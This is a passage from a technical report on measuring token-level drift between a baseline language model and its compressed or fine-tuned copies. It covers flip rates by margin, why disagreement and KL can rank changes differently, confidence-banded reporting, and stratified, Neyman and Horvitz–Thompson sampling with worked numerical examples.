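$$\text{disagreement rate}=\int_0^\infty \rho(g)\,\Phi(-g/\sigma)\,dg\approx 0.4\,\rho(0)\,\sigma$$

The approximation holds when σ is small enough for the density to be roughly flat over the margins the change can reach. (The 0.4 is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$.) For example, if 2% of positions have margins below 0.1 and another 2% have margins between 0.1 and 0.2, the density near zero is about 0.2, and σ = 0.2 gives a rate of about 1.6%. Doubling the number of near-ties has the same effect on this rate as doubling the size of the change, so nobody can tell the two apart from the rate alone. Felicio tested a version of this product that uses the average size of the change in place of σ. For five sets of text, with no fitted constant, the median measured rate was 0.93 to 1.09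 times the prediction.

### How well the normal curve fits

The curve's shape has some direct support. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined compressed diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. With σ fitted to the data, the curve differed from the observed flip rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points on the model LLaDA and 0.8 on Dream. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped on LLaDA and 51% on Dream.

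A harder test is to estimate σ without looking at any flips. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) did this for reward models, which score answers so that software can choose the better of two. The margin here is the difference between the two scores. Between 89% and 100% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization had margins below 2σ, as the formula predicts. However, the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and compression method, typically by 20–45%. It predicted too few for some language models acting as judges, whose margin is the gap between the logits for "A" and "B". In the worst case, the predicted flip rate was 23.6% and the observed rate was 37.6%, because some flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a normal curve allows almost none. The formula helps explain why rates differ, but an evaluator who can run both models should count the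 flips instead.

The reward models also show how strongly the distribution of margins affects the share of decisions that change. One 4-bit format changed 6.8% of the decisions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.2% of those of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The share of decisions with margins below 2σ was 24.9% for the smaller model and 7.0% for the larger one. Within a single benchmark, flip rates reached 12–13% on deliberately tricky comparisons and stayed in the low single digits on easy chat.

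Assuming that the changes average zero is reasonable for compression. In Felicio's data, 50.4% of the changes at low-margin positions narrowed the gap between the top two tokens and the rest widened it. Training is meant to make particular tokens more or less likely, so its changes may not average zero. If the change favors the top token by $\mu$ on average, the flip probability becomes $\Phi(-(g+\mu)/\sigma)$. With σ = 0.2, random noise practically never flips a position with a margin of 2, but fine-tuning that moves the difference by an average of 2.5 against the top token ($\mu=-2.5$) flips it 99.4% of the time. A flip at a high-margin position is therefore a sign of either severe damage or a targeted change.

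### Disagreement and KL can rank changes in opposite order

Consider two positions at which only two tokens are possible:

| | Baseline | Modified | Margin | Change in logit difference | Top token differs | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.08 | yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Confident | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.20 | 4.6 | 3.2 | no | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The change at the confident position is 40 times larger in logits and more than 200 times larger in KL, but only the change at the near-tie counts toward the disagreement rate. Which change matters more depends partly on how the service picks tokens. Under greedy decoding, only the near-tie changes the output. Under sampling at temperature 1, it hardly changes what users see, while the unlikely token at the confident position now appears in 1 of 5 responses instead of 1 in 100. If that token begins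 an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold, a comparison of top tokens would miss a serious change.

Disagreement and KL can still rank two modifications in opposite orders after averaging over positions. Suppose modification A changes only 10 of every 100 positions, each in the same way as the near-tie, and modification B changes only 10 of every 100, each in the same way as the confident position. A has a disagreement rate of 10% and a mean KL of 0.00008, while B has a disagreement rate of zero and a mean KL of 0.018.

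Compression rarely produces such extreme cases, but a few positions can still supply most of the average KL. This helps to explain why KL put some of Felicio's compressed copies in the wrong order when the texts differed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models were almost certain of most tokens, and a few positions accounted for most of the divergence. On ordinary prose, the divergence was spread more evenly. For each of nine models, the same square root of KL corresponded to 1.6 to 2.6 times as many flips on continuations of Wikipedia text as on GSM8K. Total variation avoids most of this problem. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied small models that make a decision in a single pass and found a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation under weight rounding, close to Felicio's 1.05.

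### Where token-level differences concentrate

The mildest case is the compressed copy of Qwen3-8B from the previous sections, which disagreed with the original at 1.9% of positions. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* describes these differences as swapped synonyms and punctuation, with no factual errors, spread evenly through the answers. However, the comparison covered only 15 prompts. It also used teacher forcing, which returns the copy to the original text after every difference, so it cannot show how the changed tokens would have affected the rest of the answer.

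Heavier compression has clearer effects. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 3-bit copy on the same partial solutions to mathematics problems. Among tokens that appeared at least 50 times, average KL was highest for words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting. Across positions, KL had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens.

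This pattern can reverse when the damage is severe. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B and several lower-precision copies. The 6-bit copy's answers differed from the 8-bit copy's on 15.8% of the questions, and its divergence tended to be larger where the 8-bit copy was uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.41). The 3-bit copy's answers differed on 74.3% of the questions, and it was right about as often as random guessing. Its divergence tended to be larger where the 8-bit copy was confident (a rank correlation of −0.41), because a nearly random answer is furthest from a confident one.

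Reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions at few token positions, but these include some where the original model was confident. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by two reinforcement learning recipes, using the trained versions' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The original and trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one recipe, DAPO, and at more than 98% under the other, SimpleRL. SimpleRL's changes were mostly at positions where the original model was uncertain. DAPO also overturned some confident predictions, as one would expect of a targeted change. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more positions than either recipe.

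Differences were most concentrated in a comparison between a base model and a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-0.6B-Base write solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks and scored every position with the much larger Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The differences had an average Gini coefficient of 0.936, where 0 means that every position contributes equally to the total difference and a value close to 1 means that a few positions contribute nearly all of it. The largest differences came early, most often about 5% of the way into a solution, and words about planning were 7.5 times as common at those positions as in the text overall.

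These positions overlapped strongly with those where the base model was uncertain, but the measure explains some of the overlap. Shen and colleagues used cross-entropy, which equals the base model's entropy plus the KL between the two models. A position where the base model is uncertain therefore scores high even if the reasoning model gives the same distribution. The two models also differ in both size and training, so 0.936 is not a value to expect from a typical update.

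### Do unrelated compression methods converge near 40%?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, hypothesizes that very different kinds of damage may lead to the same disagreement rate because margins limit how many tokens can flip. The hypothesis is based on two measurements under greedy decoding. Storing Qwen3-14B's attention cache (its saved computations for earlier tokens) in 8-bit numbers changed about 40% of tokens. Compressing the weights of Qwen3-32B with AWQ, a 4-bit method, changed 137 of 320 tokens (42.8%).

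In Verma's explanation, margins in mathematics and code are typically 1 to 3 logits, and once a modification moves the logits by that much, each contested token flips about half the time. The overall disagreement rate then depends on the margins in the text rather than on the source of the damage. To test this, Verma proposes plotting histograms of the baseline's margins and of the size of each method's logit changes. The disagreement rate should match the share of positions where the change exceeds the margin, and it should be near 40% for any method whose changes are 1 to 3 logits. Nobody has reported running the test.

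The evidence is limited. Even if the 320 tokens were independent, the second figure would have a 95% interval of about 37% to 48%. Verma also notes that the AWQ copy used a different 16-bit number format from its baseline, which could explain some of the disagreement. Ordinary rounding error may not be the whole explanation, because mean KL was 7.61 in one case and 6.86 in the other, whereas Felicio's 4-bit copies made by simple rounding had a median of 0.108.

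The proposed test also needs to compare the change with the margin at each position, because two separate histograms don't show which change goes with which margin. It must account for the direction of the change too, since a change larger than the margin flips the top two tokens only if it favors the runner-up, which happens about half the time. A disagreement rate of 40% would then require changes larger than the margin at about 80% of positions, unless many flips came from lower-ranked tokens.

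Disagreement can rise well above 40%, so a general ceiling near that level is hard to defend. In Felicio's experiments, 94–100% of the top tokens changed at 2 bits per weight. In Khan and T's, the share of changed answers rose from 15.8% at 6 bits to 32.4% at 5, 50.6% at 4 and 74.3% at 3. Margins influence the disagreement rate at every level of damage, but they do not seem to set a common limit.

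### Whether to discard uncertain positions

An evaluator could exclude low-margin positions from the comparison because the baseline scored its top two options almost equally there. Many of the changed choices, or flips, at these positions are harmless. Shewale and colleagues found one reward model whose 4-bit copy changed 4.0% of its decisions, but accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38% because 60 decisions got worse and 59 got better. They also used six pairs of original and compressed reward models to select the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two models in a pair selected different solutions for 14.6–65.7% of the problems, but the final answer differed for only 2.6–9.6%. Near-ties can flip even when the model has not changed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that processing more texts at once caused 62 flips, all among the 4.3%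 of positions with the smallest margins.

The argument for keeping low-confidence positions is that the token chosen there often sets the direction of the answer. The 3-bit model that diverged most at words like "Wait" also wrote much longer solutions, averaging 23,400 tokens instead of 5,200, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. Lotfi and colleagues found 139 errors in which it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 for the original model. When they lowered the logits of 50 words that express hesitation, such errors fell by up to 58%. Penalizing 50 random tokens had no consistent effect, which is good evidence that the changes at the hesitation words caused some of the harm.

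Experiments that swap tokens between models support the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues let the reasoning model choose the next token at the roughly 8% of positions where the models differed most, and the small base model recovered most of the larger model's reasoning ability. In *Sparse but Critical*, a small number of tokens from the trained model restored the gains from reinforcement learning, and a similarly small number from the original model erased them. These experiments show that a small share of tokens can determine the outcome, and that a margin cutoff would remove many of those tokens. They do not show that uncertain positions matter in general, because both groups chose positions by how much the models differed rather than by margin.

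The stronger objection is that a cutoff can produce almost any result. In the earlier example, where 15% of positions have a margin of 0.1, excluding positions with margins below 0.2 reduces the measured disagreement from 4.6% to roughly zero, even though the modified model and its users' experience are unchanged.

A margin measures how easily a token flips, but neither the margin nor the number of flips shows how the answer changes. Felicio describes two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same disagreement rate, one of which lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. It is better to keep all positions, report the uncertain ones separately, and judge harm by letting the models continue from a sample of the flips. *RATIO* (Bao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It uses teacher forcing to find tokens that compression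 makes more likely, then checks freely written solutions to see whether those tokens occur alongside wrong answers or repetition. These tokens differ from model to model, so a fixed list of harmless words would not work.

### Reporting disagreement by baseline confidence

To report disagreement by confidence, the evaluator sorts positions into bands by the baseline's margin and reports each band's share of the sample, number of positions and prompts, and disagreement rate. *Precision on Demand* (2026) takes a similar approach with a small local model, reporting flip rates for each tenth of positions ordered by uncertainty. It also separates numbers and operators from words and punctuation, which is useful for arithmetic because a changed digit directly changes the answer.

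Rates within bands also make it possible to compare checks that used different texts. Suppose that two suppliers sell compressed copies of the same baseline. One checks copy X on arithmetic, where the baseline is usually confident, and the other checks copy Y on casual chat:

| Baseline margin | X: share of positions | X: disagreement | Y: share of positions | Y: disagreement | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
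| Under 0.25 | 2% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.25 to 1 | 8% | 5% | 25% | 3% | 16% |
| Over 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 65% | 0.05% | 78% |
| Observed rate | | 1.1% | | 2.8% | |
| Standardized rate | | 2.7% | | 1.7% | |

Going by the observed rates, Y looks more than twice as bad. But Y disagrees less than X in every band, and its higher total comes entirely from the larger number of near-ties in chat. The standardized rate corrects for this by applying the same shares to both copies:

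$$D_{\text{std}}=\sum_b w_b\,d_b$$

where $d_b$ is a copy's disagreement rate in band $b$ and $w_b$ is that band's share in a common distribution of margins. Epidemiologists do the same with age groups when they compare death rates between a young country and an old one.

The evaluator should take the common shares from a declared population, such as the traffic of the service that will use the model, and fix them before seeing the results. Standardizing corrects only for the mix of margins, so if X does badly on arithmetic for some other reason, its rates in each band will still reflect that. For a claim about one service, the right figure is the ordinary rate from a random sample of that service's traffic, and the bands help explain it.

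High-margin bands distinguish best between modifications of different sizes. In the first table of this section, a 20% larger change raised the flip chance by a tenth at a margin of 0.1 and multiplied it by 4.6 at a margin of 0.6. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for two ways of rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits. The cruder method flipped more tokens at every level of uncertainty, but the ratio between the two methods was largest, up to threefold, where the original model was most certain. However, flips are so rare in high-margin bands that a simple random sample may contain hardly any. In confident text, low-margin bands contain few positions, but an evaluator can sample them more heavily and reweight the results to compensate.

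The margin is usually a better basis for bands than entropy because it determines how large a change is needed to flip the top token. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, entropy is moderate (0.69 nats), but the margin is zero and the slightest change decides which token ranks first. If the top token has probability 0.10, the next has 0.05 and hundreds of others share the rest, entropy is much higher, but a flip requires a larger change because the margin is 0.69 in log-probability.

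Rounding limits how narrow the bands can be. Many models compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. At the logit sizes in Felicio's tests, this format could represent only steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. As a result, between 0.15% and 6.21% of positions had an exact tie for the highest logit, and a band such as "0.05 to 0.1" could be partly or wholly empty. Felicio recomputed the final layer in 32-bit precision for every analysis of margins. An evaluator who cannot do this should use wide bands and report exact ties separately.

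### Why the bands must come from the baseline alone

Modifications change margins as well as top tokens. *HiFA4* (2026) compared a model and its 4-bit version on questions that both answered correctly, and found that direct 4-bit quantization shifted the distribution of margins noticeably toward zero. If the evaluator sorted positions into bands by the modified model's margin, the damage would partly determine each position's band.

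Suppose the baseline is confident at 1,000 positions. The modification makes the model uncertain at 200 of them and changes the top token at 60 of those 200. With bands based on the baseline, the confident band has 1,000 positions and a disagreement rate of 6%. With bands based on the modified model, the confident band has 800 positions and no disagreement, because the 60 changes are counted in a lower-confidence band, where readers expect disagreement. Worse damage moves more positions out of the confident band.

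Requiring both models to be confident does not help, because it would exclude the same 200 positions. Averaging the two margins has a similar flaw. At a flip, the modified model prefers another token, often by only a little, so positions with flips would tend to have lower averages than positions without flips where the original model was equally confident.

Using the baseline also keeps the bands the same for every modified model. If an evaluator tests five compressed copies on one text, each band contains the same positions for all five, so any difference between their rates comes from the copies. *Precision on Demand* sorts positions by the uncertainty of its low-precision model because its software has to decide during generation whether to recompute a token at higher precision, when only the low-precision output exists. In a drift check, the evaluator can run the baseline once, record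 its margins, and assign every position to a band before looking at the modified model's output.

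## Sampling uncertain positions more heavily and weighting the results back

A band that holds 3% of positions can contain most of the disagreements, but only about 3% of a simple random sample will come from that band. The evaluator assigns bands from the baseline alone, and so can use them to choose the sample as well as to report results. The evaluator compares more positions where the baseline is unsure, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

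The example used throughout this section has a million positions in three bands:

| Band | Positions | Share | Disagreement rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 850,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 0.085 points |
| Middle | 120,000 | 12% | 3% | 0.36 points |
| Uncertain | 30,000 | 3% | 30% | 0.90 points |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100% | | 1.345% |

Two-thirds of the disagreements are in the uncertain band. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and can compare at most 2,000 positions. The calculations treat positions as independent, as if each came from a different response. Sampling several positions per response would raise the standard errors, because positions in the same response are correlated.

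### A separate sample from each band

A simple random sample of 2,000 positions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01345\times0.98655}{2000}}\approx 0.26 \text{ percentage points}$$

Part of this error comes from the mix of positions. One sample might include 45 uncertain positions and another 75, and the second will usually show more disagreement. Stratified sampling removes this source of error by fixing the number of positions from each band, or stratum. If band $h$ has share $W_h$ of the population and the evaluator finds a disagreement rate $\hat d_h$ among $n_h$ sampled positions, the estimate and its variance are

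$$\hat D=\sum_h W_h\hat d_h,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat D)=\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h},\qquad \sigma_h^2=d_h(1-d_h)$$

Proportional allocation gives each band the same share of the sample as it has of the population, here 1,700, 240 and 60 positions. The standard error falls to 0.23 points. The improvement is small because the band with most of the disagreements still gets only 60 comparisons.

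The theory goes back to *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), which compared random sampling with choosing a sample by hand to resemble the population. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had chosen 29 of the 214 districts in Italy's 1921 census so that certain averages matched the national ones. Neyman showed that estimates from such a sample could be biased unless the quantity of interest had a straight-line relationship with the matched averages. When he plotted income against the birth rate, one of the matched averages, the line was far from straight. A set of texts picked by hand to match the average margin of real traffic has the same weakness.

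### Neyman allocation

The British statistician A. L. Bowley, whose account of stratified sampling Neyman built on, had considered only proportional samples. Neyman dropped that restriction and asked which division of a fixed total gives the smallest variance. One more position in band $h$ lowers the variance by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. If this figure were larger in one band than in another, moving a position into that band would reduce the total variance. At the best allocation it is therefore the same in every band, which requires

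$$n_h=n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j W_j\sigma_j}$$

A band should get more positions if it is large or if its results vary a lot. The standard deviations here are 0.032, 0.171 and 0.458, so the allocation is roughly 880, 670 and 450 positions:

| Design | Confident | Middle | Uncertain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 1,700 | about 240 | about 60 | 0.258 points |
| Proportional | 1,700 | 240 | 60 | 0.231 points |
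| Equal | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.141 points |
| Neyman | 880 | 670 | 450 | 0.137 points |

A simple random sample would need about 7,100 positions to match the Neyman sample, which has a design effect of 0.28. The equal split does almost as well only because $W_h\sigma_h$ happens to be similar in the three bands.

The variance of a simple random sample, multiplied by $n$, splits into three parts:

$$\sum_h W_h(d_h-D)^2+\sum_h W_h(\sigma_h-\bar\sigma)^2+\bar\sigma^2,\qquad \bar\sigma=\sum_h W_h\sigma_h$$

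Proportional stratification removes the first part, which comes from differences between the bands' disagreement rates. Neyman allocation also removes the second part, which comes from differences between their standard deviations. In the example, these parts are 20% and 52% of the total. If every band had the same standard deviation, Neyman allocation would be the same as proportional allocation.

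Neyman used unequal allocation in a survey of Polish workers. He thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from an area where 60% of people were workers as from one where 5% were. He also warned against always leaving out the second area, because it could contain as many workers in total. Leaving out confident positions would be a mistake for the same reason. In the example, only one in 1,000 of them changes, but that makes 850 disagreements.

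### Horvitz–Thompson weights

On average, the Neyman sample contains about 1 disagreement in the confident band, 20 in the middle band and 135 in the uncertain band. That is 156 out of 2,000, or 7.8%, nearly six times the true rate. This plain average is too high because 22.5% of the sampled positions are uncertain, compared with 3% of the population. With a tolerance of 2%, an evaluator who reported the plain average would reject a model that should pass. An evaluator who sampled uncertain positions even more heavily would get a higher figure from the same two models.

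The general correction is due to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the models disagree at position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the position enters the sample $s$. The estimated number of disagreements in the population is

$$\hat Y=\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A position with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 positions. Over repeated samples, position $i$ contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $y_i$. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as no $\pi_i$ is zero. In the example:

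| Band | Inclusion probability | Weight | Disagreements found | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 880 / 850,000 | 966 | 1 | 966 |
| Middle | 670 / 120,000 | 179 | 20 | 3,582 |
| Uncertain | 450 / 30,000 | 66.7 | 135 | 9,000 |
| All | | | 156 | 13,548 |

Dividing by a million gives 1.355%, which differs slightly from 1.345% because the counts are rounded. For a stratified sample, this is the same calculation as $\sum_h W_h\hat d_h$.

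The formula also works without bands. The evaluator can give each position its own inclusion probability, which rises smoothly as the margin falls, and decide independently whether to include it. The weights in such a sample don't add up to exactly a million, but *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* includes a version that rescales them so that they do.

### Running the baseline first

The evaluator needs to know each position's band before choosing which positions to compare. In two-phase sampling, the evaluator first runs the baseline on a large random sample of texts and sorts the positions into bands by margin. The evaluator then draws a smaller sample from each band and compares the two models only at those positions.

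Because the band shares are now estimates, the variance increases by approximately $\frac{1}{n'}\sum_h W_h(d_h-D)^2$, where $n'$ is the number of positions in the first phase. The Neyman sample's standard error rises from 0.137 points to 0.138 with 100,000 first-phase positions and to 0.141 with 20,000. A first phase of 10,000 positions is too small because it would contain about 300 uncertain positions, and the allocation requires 450.

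*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), which looked for signs that a model had seen particular texts in training, gives an idea of how much targeting can reduce the sample. If a share $\rho$ of positions carries the signal, uniform sampling needs about $1/\rho$ times as many positions as a method that selects only those. Here, a uniform sample would need about 15,000 positions to include 450 uncertain ones, or 33 times as many. The reduction is smaller for the overall disagreement rate, a factor of about 3.6, because that rate also depends on the other two bands.

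### Correcting a cheap proxy

The difference estimator uses a cheap guess at every position and measures its error on a sample. Suppose that the modified model is available only through a paid API and the evaluator suspects that the provider compressed it. The evaluator could make a compressed copy of the baseline and record where that copy disagrees with the original. Let $x_i$ be 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. The estimated disagreement rate of the real modified model is

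$$\hat D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i-x_i}{\pi_i}$$

The first term is the proxy's disagreement rate at all $N$ positions, and the second estimates how far that rate is from the true one. The result is unbiased even when the proxy is poor. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives the variance of the stratified version, which uses the spread of the errors $y_i-x_i$ within each stratum in place of the spread of $y_i$.

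Suppose that in the uncertain band the proxy disagrees with the baseline at 25% of positions and the modified model at 30%. Both disagree at 20%, only the modified model at 10%, and only the proxy at 5%. The average error is 10% − 5% = 5 points, and adding it to the proxy's 25% gives the correct 30%. The variance of the errors is 0.1475, compared with 0.21 for $y_i$ itself, so with 450 comparisons the standard error for this band falls from 2.2 to 1.8 points. If the proxy's disagreements were unrelated to the modified model's, the variance would rise to about 0.40 and the standard error to 3.0 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but less precise than one made without the proxy.

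A compromise is to multiply the proxy by a coefficient $b$ before subtracting it. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, write the corrected average for a stratum as

$$\bar y_s+b\,(\bar x_U-\bar x_s)$$

where $\bar y_s$ and $\bar x_s$ are averages over the sampled positions and $\bar x_U$ is the proxy's average over the whole stratum. With $b=0$ this ignores the proxy, and with $b=1$ it is the difference estimator. The best value is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is 0.67 in the example and would lower the standard error to 1.7 points. Choosing $b$ from separate data keeps the estimate unbiased. Fitting it to the same sample can add both bias and noise, especially when the sample is small.

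### Tests on language models

The published tests estimate average scores, not token-level drift, but they use the same designs.

Mozer and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade 25,996 student essays that people had already graded. They grouped the essays by ChatGPT's score and by length, then revealed the human scores for 30% of them. Compared with using every human score, the variance was 3.31 times as high when they used only a simple random sample of human scores, and 2.55 times as high when they used such a sample to correct ChatGPT's scores. Stratifying the sample lowered the ratio to 1.93 with proportional allocation and 1.88 with Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation's small advantage is a best case, because it used the true standard deviations, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Stratification reduced the variance by about 20% in this test and in another with 5,294 essays, and Mozer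 and colleagues recommend proportional allocation for most purposes.

Neyman allocation helped more in active testing, which chooses the most informative test questions to label and uses them to estimate the score on the whole set. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cheaper model ten times on every question and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. They put the questions with no variation in one stratum and divided the rest into four more. They then used the agreement among the ten answers to guess each stratum's standard deviation. With 70 labels, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score) was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. Across four benchmarks, the method needed on average 22.9% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

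They also compared ways of allocating samples among fixed strata, using a corrected version of MMLU. Proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of uniform sampling's. Allocation based on the low-compute model's guesses of the standard deviations reduced it to 83.7%, and allocation based on the true standard deviations reduced it to 82.8%, so the guesses gave nearly all the available gain.

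The drift example shows a 72% reduction in variance, far more than in either test, because its largest standard deviation is more than 14 times its smallest. In the essay test, the standard deviations of the errors in ChatGPT's scores differed by a factor of about 1.6 at most. A confident token under light compression almost never changes, whereas an easy exam question or a routine essay can still give an unexpected result. An evaluator should therefore expect large gains from Neyman allocation only if a pilot sample shows that disagreement is concentrated in small bands.

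Liu, Zou and colleagues examined how much each refinement adds to proportional sampling within strata based on an automatic score. After they sorted responses into ten bins by that score, the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00–5.27% in their main tests, because the bins had already captured most of the score's information. The same would apply to a drift proxy that depends only on the baseline's margin. A compressed copy could still help, because it may show which uncertain positions are likely to flip.

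Their results also show that a complicated method can look better than it is when the comparison is weak. On data from 19 question-answering systems, one method that chose items adaptively beat its own uniform version for 18 systems but beat the proportional stratified average for only four.

### Estimating KL over whole responses

Horvitz–Thompson weighting made no useful difference in one experiment on KL. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared GPT-2, already trained on film reviews, with a copy that they had fine-tuned to write positive ones. They drew responses from the fine-tuned copy, so this is the KL weighted by the modified model. The simplest estimator averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each complete response. The Horvitz–Thompson version also uses the fact that the probability of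 each sampled response is known. If $p(y)$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for response $y$, and the evaluator draws $M$ responses with replacement, the inclusion probability and the estimate are

$$\pi(y)=1-(1-p(y))^M,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{y\in s}\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is the original model's probability and $s$ is the set of distinct responses drawn. With one response per prompt, both estimators gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and they were still level with five or ten responses. The formula explains why. The probability of any particular long response is tiny, so $\pi(y)$ is almost exactly $M\,p(y)$. Each response then gets a weight of about $1/M$, which is the plain average again. The experiment doesn't count against weighting a deliberately uneven sample, because it did not oversample anything.

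A different estimator reduced the standard deviation to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of responses would give. It uses Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average can be calculated. At each position, the simple estimator uses the log ratio for only the token the model drew, while the Rao–Blackwellized version computes the KL over the whole vocabulary.

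In Section 1's three-token example, the baseline's probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the modified model's are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. A response drawn from the baseline contributes 0.223, −0.223 or 0 at this position, depending on the token. The average contribution is 0.022, but the standard deviation is 0.21, almost ten times as large. The full calculation gives 0.022 every time and can never be negative. An evaluator who runs teacher forcing with complete distributions already does this calculation, and so gains precision without choosing positions.

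### Bad pilots, huge weights and unsampled bands

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the evaluator hasn't measured yet, and estimates from a small pilot can be badly wrong. A pilot of 200 confident positions has an 82% chance of finding no disagreement when the true rate is 0.1%. If the evaluator then entered zero for the confident band's standard deviation, the main sample would include no positions from that band. The estimate would center on 1.26% instead of 1.345%, which may not matter much. However, some training methods overturn confident predictions. If the true rate in that band were 1%, the pilot would still have a 13% chance of finding nothing, and the overall rate would be 2.11%. An evaluator who skipped the band would still get about 1.26% and accept a model that exceeded a 2% tolerance. Weighting can't correct this error because the sample contains no positions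 from the skipped band.

Sampling only a few positions from the confident band creates a different problem. Suppose the evaluator takes 20 confident positions, 1,180 from the middle band and 800 uncertain ones. Each confident position has a weight of 42,500. In 98% of samples, none of the 20 shows a disagreement, the estimate is close to 1.26%, and the computed standard error is about 0.08 points. In the other 2%, a single disagreement adds 4.25 points to the estimate. The estimator is unbiased, but its true standard error is 0.61 points, more than twice that of a simple random sample.

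Large weights caused problems in two studies. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried an older active-testing method that gives every question its own selection probability based on a surrogate model's uncertainty. It did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. The surrogate model was often confident about questions on which the model under test was uncertain, and the very large weights on those questions dominated the estimate. Amini and colleagues tested a popular KL estimator that adds the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ to each log ratio and subtracts 1. Occasionally the fine-tuned model generated a negative review to which the original model assigned a much higher probability, which made the ratio very large. With one response per prompt, the estimator's standard deviation was 2.54, compared with 0.16 for the simple estimator.

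A minimum sampling rate guards against these problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation before computing the allocation. Since their estimates could not exceed 0.5, no stratum's sampling rate could be more than about 1.7 times another's. In the drift example, that offset gives a standard error of 0.20 points, which loses much of the benefit. An offset of 0.05 suits rare disagreements better, giving an allocation of about 1,250, 480 and 270 positions and a standard error of 0.15 points. If the confident band's true rate were 1%, this allocation would have a standard error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.30 for the original Neyman allocation.

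The reported uncertainty can be too small even when the allocation is right. With 880 confident positions and a true disagreement rate of 0.1%, there is a 41% chance of finding no disagreement in that band. The usual formula then estimates the band's variance as zero and gives a standard error of about 0.10 points, when the true figure is 0.14. Reusing pilot results makes this worse, because they also determined how many positions each band received. Liu, Zou and colleagues moved pilot-based allocations closer to ones based only on the automatic scores. This lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. On human-preference data, the same adjustment helped in only one of eight configurations.

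An allocation chosen for one measure of drift can also be poor for another. Flips concentrate at uncertain positions, but a targeted change can produce most of its KL at confident ones, where the top token often stays the same. Neyman saw the same problem in surveys that measure several quantities at once. Unequal allocation works if all the quantities vary most in the same strata, but a wrong allocation can be worse than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. He advised proportional sampling when nobody knows in advance what a sample will have to measure.

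## Testing for drift when only sampled text is visible

An evaluator who sees only finished answers can send the same prompts to the original and modified models, collect several answers from each, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

### What the test assumes and what it covers

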